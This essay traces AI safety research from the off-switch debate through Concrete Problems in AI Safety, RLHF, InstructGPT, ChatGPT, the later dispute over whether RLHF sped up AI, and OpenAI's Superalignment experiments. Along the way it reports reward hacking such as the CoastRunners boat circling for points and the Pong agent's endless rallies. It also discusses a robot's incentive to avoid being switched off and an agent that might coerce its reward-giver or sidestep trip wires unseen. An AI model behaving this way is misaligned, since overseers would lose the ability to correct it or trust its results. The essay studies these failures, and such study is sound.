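The robot does better by pressing the button for any p above zero, even if the chance of being switched off is one in a million. This is the off-switch problem again, and it arises even though nobody gave the robot a survival instinct.

LeCun replied in *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* that he understood this perfectly well. He wrote that it would matter only in a fantasy world where people were clever enough to build superintelligent machines but "ridiculously stupid" about the machines' objectives. He has an obvious remedy in the coffee example, which is for the designer to subtract c points for pressing the button. The robot then leaves the person alone whenever c is greater than p.

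The remedy works in the example because the designer knows about the button. Russell's argument refutes the claim that an instinct for self-preservation has to be built in, but it doesn't establish that engineers will fail to guard against it. That depends on how many similar problems exist in the real world, and on whether engineers discover the ones they missed before or after something goes badly wrong. LeCun expected engineers to succeed, as they had in making aeroplanes safe. He told Axios in *Facebook's Yann LeCun* that making AI reliable would take time, and that laws and other checks already stop profit-seeking companies from doing unlimited damage.

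### Hinton at the Royal Society

Geoffrey Hinton, the keynote speaker at a 2015 Royal Society meeting in London, admitted to Bostrom there that he kept doing research because the prospect of discovery was "too sweet". He also told Bostrom that he expected AI "no sooner than 2070".

A few minutes later Khatchadourian asked Hinton whether anyone could control such an AI. Hinton said it was like asking whether a child can control its parents. Babies do control their mothers to some extent, because mothers evolved that way, but otherwise less intelligent things have a poor record of controlling more intelligent ones.

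So Hinton already accepted the step in Bostrom's argument that LeCun rejected, at least in conversation. He disagreed about when it would matter. At 67, he could expect the danger to come long after his own career, and he did not claim that this justified his work. (He changed his mind about the date much later.)

### Why deep learning researchers could discount Russell

According to someone who was a student in Yoshua Bengio's Montreal laboratory at the time, people there dismissed Russell as a researcher of "good old-fashioned AI", the term for programs built from logic and hand-written rules. They did so even though he had co-written the main AI textbook and was not an outsider to the field.

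Deep learning researchers had recently seen the ImageNet results prove their eminent critics wrong. So a senior professor from another branch of AI who called their work dangerous could sound like one more critic who didn't understand it. The researchers also had little desire to hear bad news just as their work was starting to succeed.

The label was unfair to Russell, who had also worked on machine learning. In 2000 he and Ng published a paper on how a program can infer someone's goals from their behaviour. His argument about forgotten quantities applies whether people wrote the program's rules or trained it.

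A better reason to doubt that the argument applied was that it concerned systems that choose actions to maximise something, while the famous networks of 2012 only labelled photographs. That was beginning to change. In reinforcement learning, a system learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward, and DeepMind had combined it with deep networks to play Atari games. The Atari systems pursued an objective, so researchers could check whether they behaved as Russell predicted.

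### *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*

In June 2016, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) described five research problems in terms of ordinary machine learning. The six researchers who wrote it all worked within the field. Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and Dan Mané were at Google Brain, Google's deep learning group, and John Schulman was at OpenAI, a laboratory that Musk and others had founded the previous December. Jacob Steinhardt was at Stanford and Paul Christiano at Berkeley. One of the Future of Life Institute's grants partly funded Christiano's share of the work.

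They defined an accident as unintended and harmful behaviour that comes from poor design, and sorted accidents by what had gone wrong. The designer might have chosen the wrong objective, or the right one might be too expensive to check often. The objective might also be fine while the system learned badly, from too little data or the wrong data. To illustrate each problem, they imagined a robot that cleans an office:

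| Problem | What the robot might do |
|---|---|
| Negative side effects | knock over a vase because that is the quickest way across the room |
| Reward hacking | shut its eyes, if its reward is for seeing no mess |
| Scalable oversight | throw away a lost phone, because it can rarely ask people what they want to keep |
| Safe exploration | put a wet mop into an electrical outlet while trying out ways to mop |
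| Distributional shift | clean an office with harsh chemicals that worked well in a factory |

The vase is Russell's river again. A designer who thinks of the vase can subtract points for breaking it, but nobody can list everything a robot might damage. Amodei and colleagues therefore looked for a general penalty on changing the surroundings. The simplest version would be

reward = points for the task − λ × (difference between the room now and the room at the start)

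where λ sets how much the designer cares about the change. This fails in an instructive way. The robot would also resist changes that other people made, and might put back a chair that someone had just moved. A better version compares the room with how it would have looked if the robot had done nothing. But doing nothing is hard to define as well, since a robot that suddenly stops while carrying a heavy box may drop it.

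"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" did not solve the problem of side effects, and acknowledged this, but it proposed a first experiment that a graduate student could run. An agent in a simple simulated room would be rewarded for moving a block, with vases scattered around differently each time, to test whether it learned to avoid them without being told to. The paper suggested similar experiments for the other problems. For distributional shift, it proposed training a speech recogniser on a standard dataset so that it would indicate when it was likely to be wrong about noisy or accented speech.

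"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" also answered the half of Ng's objection that Russell's story had not. A researcher who thought superintelligence was centuries away could still start work on any of the paper's five problems and publish the results.

### The boat that would not finish the race

In December 2016 Jack Clark and Amodei, who had moved to OpenAI, described a memorable example of reward hacking in *Faulty reward functions in the wild*. OpenAI was training agents on *CoastRunners*, a boat-racing game. Human players try to finish quickly and ahead of the other boats, but the game gives points for hitting targets along the route, not for progress round the course. The researchers assumed that a boat with a high score would race well, and used the score as the reward.

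The agent found a lagoon where it could circle and knock over three targets, timing each lap so that it returned just as they reappeared. It caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, but scored on average 20% higher than human players.

A calculation with made-up numbers shows why. Suppose each target is worth 10 points and the course has 50 targets, so a perfect race earns 500. One circle of the lagoon earns 30. After 17 circles the boat has 510 points, and it keeps gaining for as long as the game continues. The training had worked as designed and found the behaviour with the highest reward, but this was not the behaviour anyone wanted.

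DeepMind (2020) later explained the mistake as a badly chosen intermediate reward. Designers often give an agent some points along the way because it would take too long to stumble on the finish line by chance. There is a safe way to do this. The designer gives every position a value Φ, such as the distance covered along the course, and rewards only the change:

extra reward = Φ(new position) − Φ(old position)

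(The full formula can also give later rewards less weight.) A boat that goes in a circle ends where it started, so it loses on the way back all the extra reward it gained on the way out. This works for the boat only because someone could write down what progress in a race means. Nobody has a formula for progress towards a clean office, let alone a well-run company. OpenAI suggested having people demonstrate the task or judge the agent's attempts, and thought that even a very small amount of human feedback might have stopped the circling.

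The boat example is evidence against LeCun's view that only very stupid people would choose a bad objective. Experts chose this one, and two of the *Concrete Problems* authors worked at OpenAI. The example also supports his confidence in engineering, since anyone watching the screen could see the problem and no one was hurt. Amodei and colleagues had written that developers could often correct such failures in simple systems without much harm, but they expected the problem to get worse as agents became more capable and acted over longer periods.

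### From hostility to polite indifference

The student from Bengio's laboratory had gone into deep learning partly because of the risk of extinction, and he recalls how reactions to that concern changed. When he arrived in 2013, he thought the experts might have good reasons not to worry, might be looking forward to AI replacing humanity, or might not have thought about the risk. He found that most had not thought about it. Over drinks, someone asked what would happen once AI surpassed people. He said it would probably eat the earth, and the others looked at him as if he were crazy.

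After *Superintelligence* appeared, researchers had to respond, if only because journalists kept asking them about it. Bengio, who thought people were reading too much science fiction, sent the laboratory a link to a radio interview in which he had played down the danger. The student disagreed, and the discussion drew 66 replies, 11 from Bengio. Around the same time, Bengio argued in person that whales have bigger brains than people but are not superintelligent. Almost everyone the student talked to in those years mocked him or accused him of fear-mongering.

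By 2016 the mockery had mostly stopped. *Concrete Problems* and a first workshop on AI safety at a major machine-learning conference had given the subject some standing, and Bengio now thought it was probably good for a few people to work on it. When the student told strangers at conferences that he was trying to stop AI from killing everyone, they said that was cool and told him about their own work on computer vision or bandit algorithms. If he asked whether they were worried too, they said not really. He felt they were politely changing the subject, as if he belonged to a cult.

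These are one campaigner's memories, written down about a decade later. Not everyone was indifferent. Rahtz (2017), in *Truth in the 'Killer Robots' Angle?*, described a "persistent sense of unease" that had grown since he became interested in AI two years earlier. But the student's account agrees well with what another observer saw in June 2016, the month *Concrete Problems* came out, at an AI safety conference held by the White House and Carnegie Mellon University.

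According to *Notes on the Safety in Artificial Intelligence conference*, written by someone concerned about the long-term risks, most speakers discussed how to make self-driving cars and medical systems reliable. Several of them feared that an accident would frighten the public and make the field lose its funding. When Eric Horvitz, who had convened the AAAI panel, called superintelligence the elephant in the room, the audience was amused. The note-taker spoke to about a dozen people from outside the existential-risk organisations. Almost none took the long-term danger seriously, and none seemed to know the actual arguments for it.

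### The original worry or a milder substitute

Amodei spoke at the same conference. He thought people paid too much attention to superintelligence and that it was too early to work on it directly. But he described the long-term dangers as "extreme versions of accident risk". He said the best way to prepare for them was to start with the safety of current systems, so for him, at least, the five problems were a way of working on the original worry.

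Some examples in "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" are mundane, such as a robot knocking over a vase, but Amodei and colleagues also wrote that a capable agent might interfere with whatever calculates its reward. If that is a person, the agent would have an incentive "to coerce or harm them in order to get reward". This is close to what Yudkowsky and Bostrom had warned about, in the vocabulary of reinforcement learning. The note-taker thought the paper was essentially similar to much of MIRI's work but far better received among mainstream researchers.

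Amodei and colleagues left out or played down other parts of the argument. They mentioned superintelligence only briefly, and wrote that extreme scenarios could lead to "unnecessarily speculative discussions that lack precision". They did not discuss an intelligence explosion or estimate how likely extinction was. They mentioned MIRI and FHI in a short paragraph on the "futurist community" near the end of the paper.

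The drawback of leaving this out was that the work appealed to people who did not share the reason for it. A researcher could study distributional shift to improve speech recognition without asking what happens when a system is too powerful to correct. Bostrom saw the problem when Khatchadourian asked him about researchers' growing interest in privacy, jobs and driverless cars. He feared that this interest would "swallow up the concerns for the longer term", though he thought it might also help to build bridges.

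For most of its readers, the new version was probably a milder substitute for the original argument. The blank looks at conferences are hard to explain otherwise. The new version was still useful, because builders had ignored the original argument for more than a decade, and within eighteen months they had test problems based on the new one. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017) gave researchers a score to improve, using a set of small simulated worlds that tested for side effects, reward hacking and other failures. Two standard learning algorithms earned the visible reward quite well but failed the tests of whether they had done what the designer meant. This was expected, since neither algorithm had any mechanism for doing so.

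However, a score can only reflect failures that someone can see. *Concrete Problems* suggested leaving a deliberate weakness in a system as a trip wire, and shutting the agent down if it exploited it. Amodei and colleagues added that a sufficiently capable agent might recognise the trap and leave it alone, while doing harm in ways that were harder to notice.

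## 2017–2022: how learning from human feedback moved from safety research into products

The boat in *CoastRunners* went round in circles because the game's score was a poor measure of how well it raced. Anyone watching could see that it was racing badly, even if they could not have written a better scoring formula. In 2017, researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind found a practical way to train systems on that sort of human judgement, mainly to make AI safer. Five years later, their method helped turn a language model into ChatGPT, and people in AI safety still argue about whether the method did more harm than good.

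### Why Christiano chose existing methods

Paul Christiano had reviewed MIRI's mathematics for Open Philanthropy and co-written "Concrete Problems in AI Safety". In November 2016 he argued that researchers might reach AGI by training larger networks with existing methods, without learning anything fundamentally new about intelligence. He called the result "prosaic AGI" and gave it a chance of more than 10%.

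He thought this possibility should probably be the largest focus of alignment research, because people could start on it immediately. Researchers who expect AGI to be a bigger version of existing systems can experiment on those systems, instead of guessing what a system built on some unknown insight will look like. Waiting would not help much, since building the bigger version would not necessarily teach anyone how to align it. Even failure would be useful, because strong evidence that nobody could align such a system might persuade developers to take another route or agree on limits.

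MIRI thought aligning prosaic AGI was probably infeasible. According to AI Impacts' *Conversation with Paul Christiano*, MIRI and Christiano also had different ideas of success. MIRI wanted a guarantee that nobody would ever create an unaligned intelligence, while Christiano only wanted to leave the next generation of intelligent systems in at least as good a position as people were in when building them. By this lower standard, an imperfect method could be well worth having.

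In *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research*, Christiano (2023) describes his intended strategy, in which people would rate a system's actions by how much they expected to like the consequences, and training would make the system favour highly rated actions. He expected trouble with very capable systems, because people might be unable to judge the consequences, or a system might behave well until it could do harm too quickly for anyone to correct it.

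Christiano hoped AI assistance would help people judge. In his own scheme, iterated amplification, a person would answer a hard question by handing parts of it to AI assistants. In debate, an idea his colleague Geoffrey Irving worked on, two AI systems would argue while a person decided who was right. Both schemes needed systems that could learn from a small amount of expensive human judgement. Before 2017, most of the machine-learning researchers Christiano talked to thought even the simple version, in which people judged without AI help, was impractical, so they weren't interested in its deeper flaws. He decided to get it working first.

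### How the method works

The simple version is now known as reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Ordinary reinforcement learning needs a reward for everything the system tries, often over thousands of hours of practice, which is too much for people to mark. In RLHF, people judge a small sample of the system's behaviour, and a second network, the reward model, learns to predict their judgements. The reward model then supplies the rewards as the system practises.

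People usually compare two attempts, because they find it easier to pick the better one than to give consistent marks. The reward model gives each attempt a score, r, and turns the scores into a prediction:

probability that a person prefers A to B = e^r(A) / (e^r(A) + e^r(B))

Suppose A scores 2 and B scores 1. Then e² is about 7.39 and e¹ about 2.72, so the predicted probability is 7.39 / 10.11, or 73%. Only the difference between the scores matters. A difference of 0 gives 50%, and a difference of 3 gives 95%. Chess ratings work the same way, and a difference of 1 in reward corresponds to about 174 rating points.

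The reward model learns as the cat-recognising network did, by reducing a loss:

loss = −ln(probability it gave to the person's actual choice)

If the person chose A, the loss is −ln(0.73), or about 0.31. If the person chose B, the loss is about 1.31, and training moves the two scores closer together or reverses their order. After enough comparisons, the scores predict people's choices about as well as the data allow.

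Reinforcement learning then makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Without a limit, this could repeat the boat's mistake, because the reward model only imitates a person's judgement and is least reliable on outputs unlike any that people have compared. For language models, researchers therefore subtract a penalty for drifting away from the original model:

adjusted reward = r(answer) − β × ln(p_new / p_old)

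Here p_new and p_old are the probabilities that the new and original models give to the answer, and β sets the strength of the penalty. With β at 0.1, suppose an ordinary answer scores 3 and the new model is 20 times as likely to write it as the original was. The penalty is 0.1 × ln(20), or 0.30, which leaves 2.70. A bizarre answer scores 3.5, but the new model is a million times as likely to write it as the original was. Its penalty is 1.38, which leaves 2.12, so training favours the ordinary answer. The penalty limits how far a model can exploit the reward model's errors, but it also discourages real improvements that are unusual.

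### The 2017 experiment

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) tested the method on simulated robots and Atari games. The six researchers included Dario Amodei of OpenAI and Shane Legg of DeepMind. Christiano had considered using a program in place of human judges, but Amodei, then his manager, convinced him that feedback from real people would be more compelling.

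The agent never saw the score. Contractors read a one- or two-sentence description of the task, watched pairs of clips lasting a second or two, and picked the better clip in three to five seconds. They could also call the clips equal or say they could not compare them. To allow for mistakes, Christiano and colleagues assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time, which would lower a predicted 73% chance that a person prefers a given clip to 71%.

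| Task | Human comparisons | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Eight simulated robot tasks | 700 per task | nearly as good as training on the real reward |
| Seven Atari games | 5,500 per game | substantial learning on most games |
| Backflips by a simulated robot | 900 | consistent backflips, landing upright |

In the racing game Enduro, agents trained on the real score had difficulty learning to overtake because they rarely managed it by chance. Human judges rewarded any progress towards passing another car, and the agent trained on their feedback did better. But in Q*bert, the agent trained on human feedback never got past the first level, possibly because the short clips confused the judges.

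The backflip best showed what the method was for, since nobody had an obvious formula for a good backflip. The method also meant that human judgement was no longer too expensive to use. The backflip took less than an hour of feedback, and an Atari run needed about $25 of computing and about $36 of human labour at the American minimum wage.

The experiment also produced a new example of reward hacking. When the researchers collected all the comparisons at the beginning, a Pong agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, which led to very long rallies. The reward model was trained only on early, clumsy play, so it learned only part of what the game rewards. Collecting new comparisons throughout training prevented this.

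These were small tests. Each result with human judges on the robot tasks and Atari games came from a single run, and the researchers themselves gave the feedback for the backflip. But other laboratories knew the tasks and could compare the scores with their own. The paper cited Bostrom's and Russell's worry about wrong objectives as one reason for the work.

### From robots to InstructGPT

Christiano wanted to apply RLHF to language next. In mid-2017 he and Alec Radford of OpenAI built a prototype, but it didn't look promising enough to scale up. In 2018 Irving started a larger team, which finished its first version for language models in 2019. Irving then left for DeepMind, and Christiano took over OpenAI's language-model alignment team (Filan 2021). A second paper made the method look ready for products. Christiano left at the start of 2021 to work on theory, and Jan Leike, a co-author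 of the 2017 paper who had moved from DeepMind, took over the team.

In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) applied the method to GPT-3, which had learned to continue text rather than to do what a user asked. When they showed GPT-3 a piece of code and asked what a list in it was for, it produced four multiple-choice answers, as if the question came from an exam. Their version, InstructGPT, gave a nearly correct explanation.

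They trained it in three steps:

1. Contractors, about 40 in all, wrote good answers to prompts, and GPT-3 learned to imitate them. This is called supervised fine-tuning, and it used about 13,000 prompts.
2. The contractors ranked between four and nine answers to each of about 33,000 prompts, and a reward model learned from the rankings. Ranking nine answers gives 36 pairs to learn from.
3. The fine-tuned model practised on another 31,000 prompts, with the reward model scoring its answers and a penalty for drift.

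The reward model predicted its own contractors' choices correctly 72% of the time. The contractors agreed with one another about 73% of the time, so the model predicted a contractor's choice about as well as another contractor would have.

The main test was which answers people preferred. Ouyang and colleagues trained models with 1.3 billion, 6 billion and 175 billion parameters (another word for weights), and reported these comparisons:

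| InstructGPT | Opponent | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 billion | GPT-3, 175 billion, with or without examples in the prompt | people preferred InstructGPT |
| 175 billion | GPT-3, 175 billion, no examples | InstructGPT won 85% of the time |
| 175 billion | GPT-3, 175 billion, with examples | InstructGPT won 71% of the time |
| 175 billion | GPT-3, 175 billion, after supervised fine-tuning | InstructGPT won 73% of the time |

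The first result is the famous one. Human raters preferred the smallest InstructGPT model's outputs to those of GPT-3, a model more than 100 times its size that had not been trained on human demonstrations. Ouyang and colleagues scored all the other models against a 175-billion-parameter model that had been trained on demonstrations, and they did not claim that the smallest InstructGPT beat it. This detail became important in the later dispute.

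InstructGPT also invented facts about half as often as GPT-3 on tasks such as summarising a given text (21% against 41%). It scored worse on some standard language tests, a drop that Ouyang and colleagues called an "alignment tax". Mixing some ordinary next-word training into the last step reversed most of the drop. The supervised and reinforcement-learning runs for the largest model together took less than 2% of the computation used to train GPT-3.

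The model still had obvious faults. When asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating, it offered several reasons. It usually followed harmful instructions, and when told to be as biased as possible, it wrote more toxic text than GPT-3. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that they had matched the model to the preferences of their contractors, their customers and themselves, not those of humanity as a whole, and that the work did not directly address problems that would arise only with superhuman systems.

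RLHF appealed to companies selling language models because it cost little and pleased users. Ouyang and colleagues concluded that, at least for their customers' uses, spending more on aligning existing models was a better investment than training larger ones. They also warned that companies might not adopt a technique with a high alignment tax. A company could benefit from RLHF without believing that AI might escape human control.

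### From WebGPT to ChatGPT

ChatGPT drew on InstructGPT and also on WebGPT, a version of GPT that could look things up on the internet. Richard Ngo, who had worked at DeepMind, joined OpenAI in 2021, when John Schulman, a co-author of "Concrete Problems", was working on WebGPT. In *What just happened?*, Ngo (2026) writes that Schulman persuaded several researchers who cared about alignment to join him by arguing that a model able to look up information would be more honest. Replying to Ngo, a member of OpenAI's reinforcement-learning team at the time recalls telling the people involved that this was not a good argument.

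One researcher described ChatGPT to Ngo as "WebGPT minus the Web". WebGPT already answered questions and had gone through RLHF, but its browsing was unreliable, so the team left browsing out of ChatGPT. Ngo believes ChatGPT also inherited much of WebGPT's code. OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Ngo does not remember how the team justified the launch in terms of safety, but expects they thought someone else would release a chatbot if they didn't.

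DeepMind was doing similar work. Irving helped start its first large language model, Gopher, in 2020 and then led work on Sparrow, a chatbot trained with RLHF. Demis Hassabis had expected the method to fail because it seemed too easy, but he later said of models trained without it, "You needed RLHF to build a real chatbot."

### The argument that safety research needed stronger models

RLHF could teach a weak model little, because the model could barely understand the feedback. In 2019 Amodei told the journalist Karen Hao that he wanted a model "strong enough that we can really have a meaningful conversation about human values". Irving agreed, and later recalled that his team had struggled to get language models to follow instructions and had concluded that they should make the models stronger.

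According to Ngo, Amodei pushed OpenAI to scale up from its first GPT model to GPT-2 and then GPT-3, whose training he expanded to 10,000 graphics chips. Ngo thinks Amodei also wanted to extend OpenAI's lead over China, so safety may not have been the only motive. Christiano, a safety researcher, told Ngo that he had not supported scaling up GPT-2.

Some evidence supports the argument. The 2017 language prototype was too weak to be useful, but InstructGPT was useful. Christiano had expected methods such as debate to start working on fairly small models, but found that they needed models roughly 100 times larger. He also saw that this weakened the case for starting early, since researchers could have worked on something else until other people built the larger models, and then studied those.

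Amodei also led the team behind OpenAI's 2020 scaling-law paper, which showed that a language model's loss falls along a smooth curve as the network, the data and the computation grow. A company could therefore train a few small models, extend the curve and estimate the loss of a much larger model before paying to train it. Ngo says the paper did a lot to make academic researchers take the possibility of AGI seriously.

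Ngo first criticised Amodei for being unwilling to hold the paper back. Then one reader pointed out that OpenAI had withheld it for about six months, and another said a well-placed source had told them that Amodei opposed publishing it. Ngo, who had no inside information about the decision, withdrew the claim but was still puzzled that a team leader's paper could appear against his wishes. Amodei left OpenAI soon afterwards and went on to lead Anthropic.

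### The dispute over RLHF

In *AI alignment topics*, Christiano had said he wanted to fund "differential progress", meaning work that advances alignment more than it advances AI in general. By 2023 many people in AI safety doubted that RLHF had met this standard.

Christiano argued in his defence that RLHF had done little to speed up AI progress. He said a company could get nearly as far by having a model imitate good answers, and that somebody was bound to develop RLHF as it became more valuable. He guessed that his work on RLHF and early language models between 2017 and 2020 had sped up AI by a few tenths of a percent, and had perhaps brought powerful AI forward by a few days.

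Christiano also argued that AI would have improved more abruptly if safety researchers had held RLHF back. Companies would have underestimated their own models for longer and spent less on them, then spent much more in a hurry once they noticed the mistake. People in the field call such unused potential an overhang. Christiano expected most of the useful safety work to happen when systems were close to being dangerous, because researchers could then study realistic failures. A sudden jump would shorten that period.

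Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, disagreed in the comments. He thought RLHF was the only substantial difference between GPT-3 and ChatGPT. He added that Anthropic, which employed many of the same people, was the only other capabilities-focused lab to set up its own RLHF system in the roughly two and a half years between the releases. He also remembered Christiano arguing earlier that RLHF was unlikely to have such a large commercial effect, though he said he might be misremembering the details.

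Christiano replied that ChatGPT succeeded because it was easy to use and because the public had not noticed how good language models had become. He pointed to two earlier OpenAI models. OpenAI had trained text-davinci-002 to imitate the answers that reviewers rated highest, and had trained the newer text-davinci-003 against a reward model. In the comparisons he had seen, text-davinci-003 was only modestly better.

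The two models may also have differed in their original training data, which makes the comparison less reliable. More importantly, both used human feedback. The comparison suggests that RLHF added a little if the term means training against a reward model, but it doesn't show what a chatbot would be like without RLHF in the broader sense of any training on people's ratings.

Habryka thought ChatGPT had added about $10 billion to investment in AI. Christiano thought this was far too high until Habryka explained that he was counting total spending of $200–500 billion a year, including spending inside companies such as Google and Microsoft. Christiano was then probably willing to accept an increase of 2–5%. He estimated that ChatGPT's release had brought powerful AI forward by one to four weeks. Habryka estimated 8 to 16 weeks, because he thought much of the money would go directly towards AGI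 and might intensify a race between Google and Microsoft. Habryka attributed at least half of ChatGPT's effect to RLHF, which would mean RLHF accounted for at least four to eight weeks.

Microsoft's Bing chatbot, known as Sydney, gave bizarre and hostile answers in early 2023, and Gwern guessed that Microsoft had trained it without RLHF. Habryka took Sydney's behaviour as evidence that a chatbot trained only by imitation was not commercially viable. But Microsoft may simply have trained it badly, since Sydney repeated itself more than some older models trained without RLHF. Sydney could also search the web, and some users put up pages to provoke it.

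Another reader suggested that RLHF might improve good answers only slightly but be much better at preventing terrible ones, which matter a lot to a company deciding whether to release a chatbot. Average ratings of the two davinci models would miss much of that benefit.

### Ngo's case against the safety researchers

Ngo made the broader accusation that self-described alignment researchers at OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic had advanced capabilities far more than alignment. They had first scaled up language models and then added RLHF. They often said that somebody else would do it anyway, but Ngo argued that this "somebody else" was most likely another group of safety researchers using the same excuse. He concluded that the distinction between capabilities and alignment had lost most of its meaning.

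Christiano claimed that RLHF was inevitable, and thought Schulman would have developed it or something equally good. But Schulman was himself partly motivated by safety, which is a good objection to the claim. Still, who developed RLHF first is weak evidence about who would have developed it second, because other companies had less reason to invent it independently once OpenAI had shown that it worked.

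Ngo also cited InstructGPT in arguing against Christiano, but he misread its results. He wrote that its smallest version had beaten a 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 trained with supervised fine-tuning, which would have been striking evidence that imitation is a poor substitute for RLHF. That fine-tuned model was only the baseline used to score the others. The relevant result is RLHF's 73% win rate over supervised fine-tuning between models of equal size, which is a clear advantage but much smaller than Ngo's reading implied.

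The figure may even overstate what a company would have lost without a reward model. The model InstructGPT was compared with had imitated answers that people wrote, whereas text-davinci-002 imitated model answers that people had rated highly, which may work better. Beth Barnes, an AI safety researcher, suggested that InstructGPT's results might also look too good because it was trained to please the people judging it, but people who had provided none of the training data preferred it to GPT-3 about as often as those who had.

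Ngo found the overhang argument even less convincing. He argued that doing something early usually lets other people build on it sooner. People who defended speeding up one part of AI assumed that another part would limit progress, but someone in AI safety was often speeding up that part too. His best example was Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, who argued that faster progress would prevent an overhang of unused hardware. Altman later planned to raise enormous sums for new chip factories, which would have increased the supply of hardware.

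One reader replied that Ngo had misunderstood the argument. Everyone agreed that working on capabilities would bring powerful AI sooner, the reader said, but the argument was that the last, most dangerous stage would take longer because it would begin when fewer chips existed. This would hold even if AI systems could improve themselves through better software alone, since they would have less hardware to run on. But another reader pointed out that this stage now seemed likely to coincide with the fastest growth in hardware spending, which would make the timing close to the worst possible.

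Ngo was more confident that people had fooled themselves than that faster progress had been bad for the world, which he did not claim to know. He thought money, prestige and the wish to do something important had pushed them towards building AI, and they could always find an argument that it would help with safety. He included himself, writing that he had joined OpenAI largely for such reasons.

### Replies to Ngo

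Another reader of Ngo's series suggested that capabilities were much easier to advance than alignment, especially while the systems were weak, so the imbalance could arise without anyone fooling themselves. A company can tell within days whether a model follows instructions better, but nobody yet knows how to tell whether a superhuman system would remain under control. So even people who worked sincerely on both would have made more progress on capabilities. This explains the imbalance, but it doesn't show that people were right to continue once they could see the imbalance.

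Sam Marks, who leads Anthropic's work on supervising AI systems whose output is hard for people to check, defended starting with RLHF. He argued that a researcher who got good results by going straight to debate would not know whether human ratings alone would have worked as well. Marks also thought that useful alignment research would almost inevitably speed up AI, because many of the most visible faults in AI products are alignment faults. If he is right, critics could not judge such research by the speed-up alone and would also have to weigh its benefits.

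Marks thought some things had gone well. Current models could probably do a lot of damage but mostly didn't, and they expressed much of their reasoning in text that people could monitor. He attributed a good part of this to the decision to build AI out of language models. But he agreed with Ngo that the arguments about overhangs looked bad or half-baked in retrospect. Ngo accepted that many things had gone better than expected, but thought this was mostly luck.

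The reply that most changed Ngo's view said that Yudkowsky, who had little enthusiasm for experiments on language models, had praised OpenAI's second paper on RLHF for language. Yudkowsky praised it because its researchers realised that the method fails if training optimises too hard against the reward model, and measured when this happens. Ngo called this surprising, and said it moved him towards thinking that RLHF was a reasonable bet that looks bad in hindsight.

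One of the researchers behind the paper *Safetywashing* reported that scores on about half the safety benchmarks they tested closely tracked models' general capabilities, including scores on tests of how well a model satisfies human preferences. A laboratory could therefore raise many of its safety scores just by training a more capable model. This supports Ngo's complaint about the label, though the correlation does not show how much any piece of research accelerated AI.

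### What evidence could decide it

The narrowest question is whether RLHF mattered much commercially, and a company could settle it by experiment. It would train two chatbots from the same original model, one to imitate highly rated answers and the other with RLHF against a reward model, and give both the same interface. Christiano would be right that RLHF mattered little commercially if users stayed with both equally and the imitator did not produce many more unacceptable answers. The test would have to include hostile users, who caused many of Sydney's failures.

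Company records could help show whether someone else would soon have developed RLHF. Plans to develop it at Google or Facebook from before November 2022, by people with no connection to AI safety, would support Christiano. If such plans appeared only after ChatGPT, Habryka's case would be stronger.

The overhang argument is harder to test because nobody can observe what would have happened with a later start. But it depends on hardware growing at much the same pace whether or not chatbots succeed. Ngo cites an estimate that AI investment accounted for 39% of real American economic growth in the first nine months of 2025. If ChatGPT's success made much of that investment happen sooner, an early start created new hardware as well as using up what already existed.

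Estimates of how much RLHF alone sped up AI run from days to a couple of months, and the evidence is too weak to narrow them much. The more serious criticism is that safety-minded people helped scale up language models. Christiano thought their part in training these models was a better argument that they had done harm than their work on RLHF. One reader who defended them against Ngo still estimated that the safety community had sped up AI by up to two to four years in total.

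## 2018–2026: safety research inside AI companies and machine-learning conferences

Most of the safety researchers whom Ngo accused of speeding up AI worked for the companies building it. Such jobs barely existed in 2011, when some of MIRI's fellows worked for room and board. Researchers at these companies had access to the strongest models, but they reported to managers who had products to ship.

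### Safety teams at DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic

DeepMind and OpenAI both had technical safety teams by 2018. That year DeepMind's team described its task as specifying what a system should do, keeping it reliable in unfamiliar conditions, and monitoring and correcting it once it is running. Jacob Hilton, who worked at OpenAI from 2018 to 2023, recalled in Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* that he had been "relatively well-insulated" from commercial pressure, but thought this would be harder now.

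Dario Amodei and several colleagues left OpenAI at the end of 2020 and founded Anthropic early the next year. Amodei later said the group had believed that larger models would keep getting better and that scaling alone would not make them safe. In May 2021 Jaan Tallinn led Anthropic's first investment round, which raised $124 million. Ten years earlier, on a call with Tallinn, Amodei had doubted that the Singularity Institute's concepts would apply to real AI at all. The round was about 250 times the institute's annual spending at the time of the call.

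Anthropic's founders argued that many safety methods can be studied only on the most capable models, and that a company that cared about safety therefore had to build such models itself. People at OpenAI had made the same argument for scaling in its early years, and Anthropic based its business plan on it. The plan put safety researchers in charge of a leading laboratory, but it also required Anthropic to sell models to pay for the next ones.

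### Superalignment and the 20% promise

In July 2023 OpenAI announced a team called Superalignment that aimed to work out within four years how to control AI systems much more intelligent than people. Its leaders were Jan Leike, who had taken over OpenAI's alignment team from Christiano, and Ilya Sutskever, an OpenAI co-founder who had helped build AlexNet. OpenAI promised the team 20% of the computing power it had secured by then.

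As worded, the promise was smaller than it sounds, because it covered a fixed amount of computing power to be used over four years, while OpenAI's total was growing quickly. Spread evenly, the promised amount came to 5% of the July 2023 total each year. If the total tripled every year, that yearly amount would be under 2% of the total after one year and about 0.6% after two.

The team's best-known experiment dealt with a problem Christiano had worried about, that people may be unable to judge a system more capable than they are. Nobody has such a system to test, so the researchers used a weak model in place of the human. A model about as capable as GPT-2 labelled the training examples, with plenty of mistakes, and GPT-4 learned from those labels. They measured how much of the gap between the two models' abilities survived the bad teaching:

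gap recovered = (student's score − teacher's score) / (score with correct labels − teacher's score)

If the teacher scores 60%, the student scores 81%, and the student would have scored 90% with correct labels, the student has recovered 21 of 30 points, or 70%. On language tasks, GPT-4 performed roughly as well as GPT-3.5, well above its teacher. The method worked much less well for training reward models. The experiment was also only an analogy for human supervision, since a small network's mistakes may not resemble a person's. But it turned one of the most speculative questions in AI safety into a score that other laboratories could try to improve. ICML published the paper in 2024.

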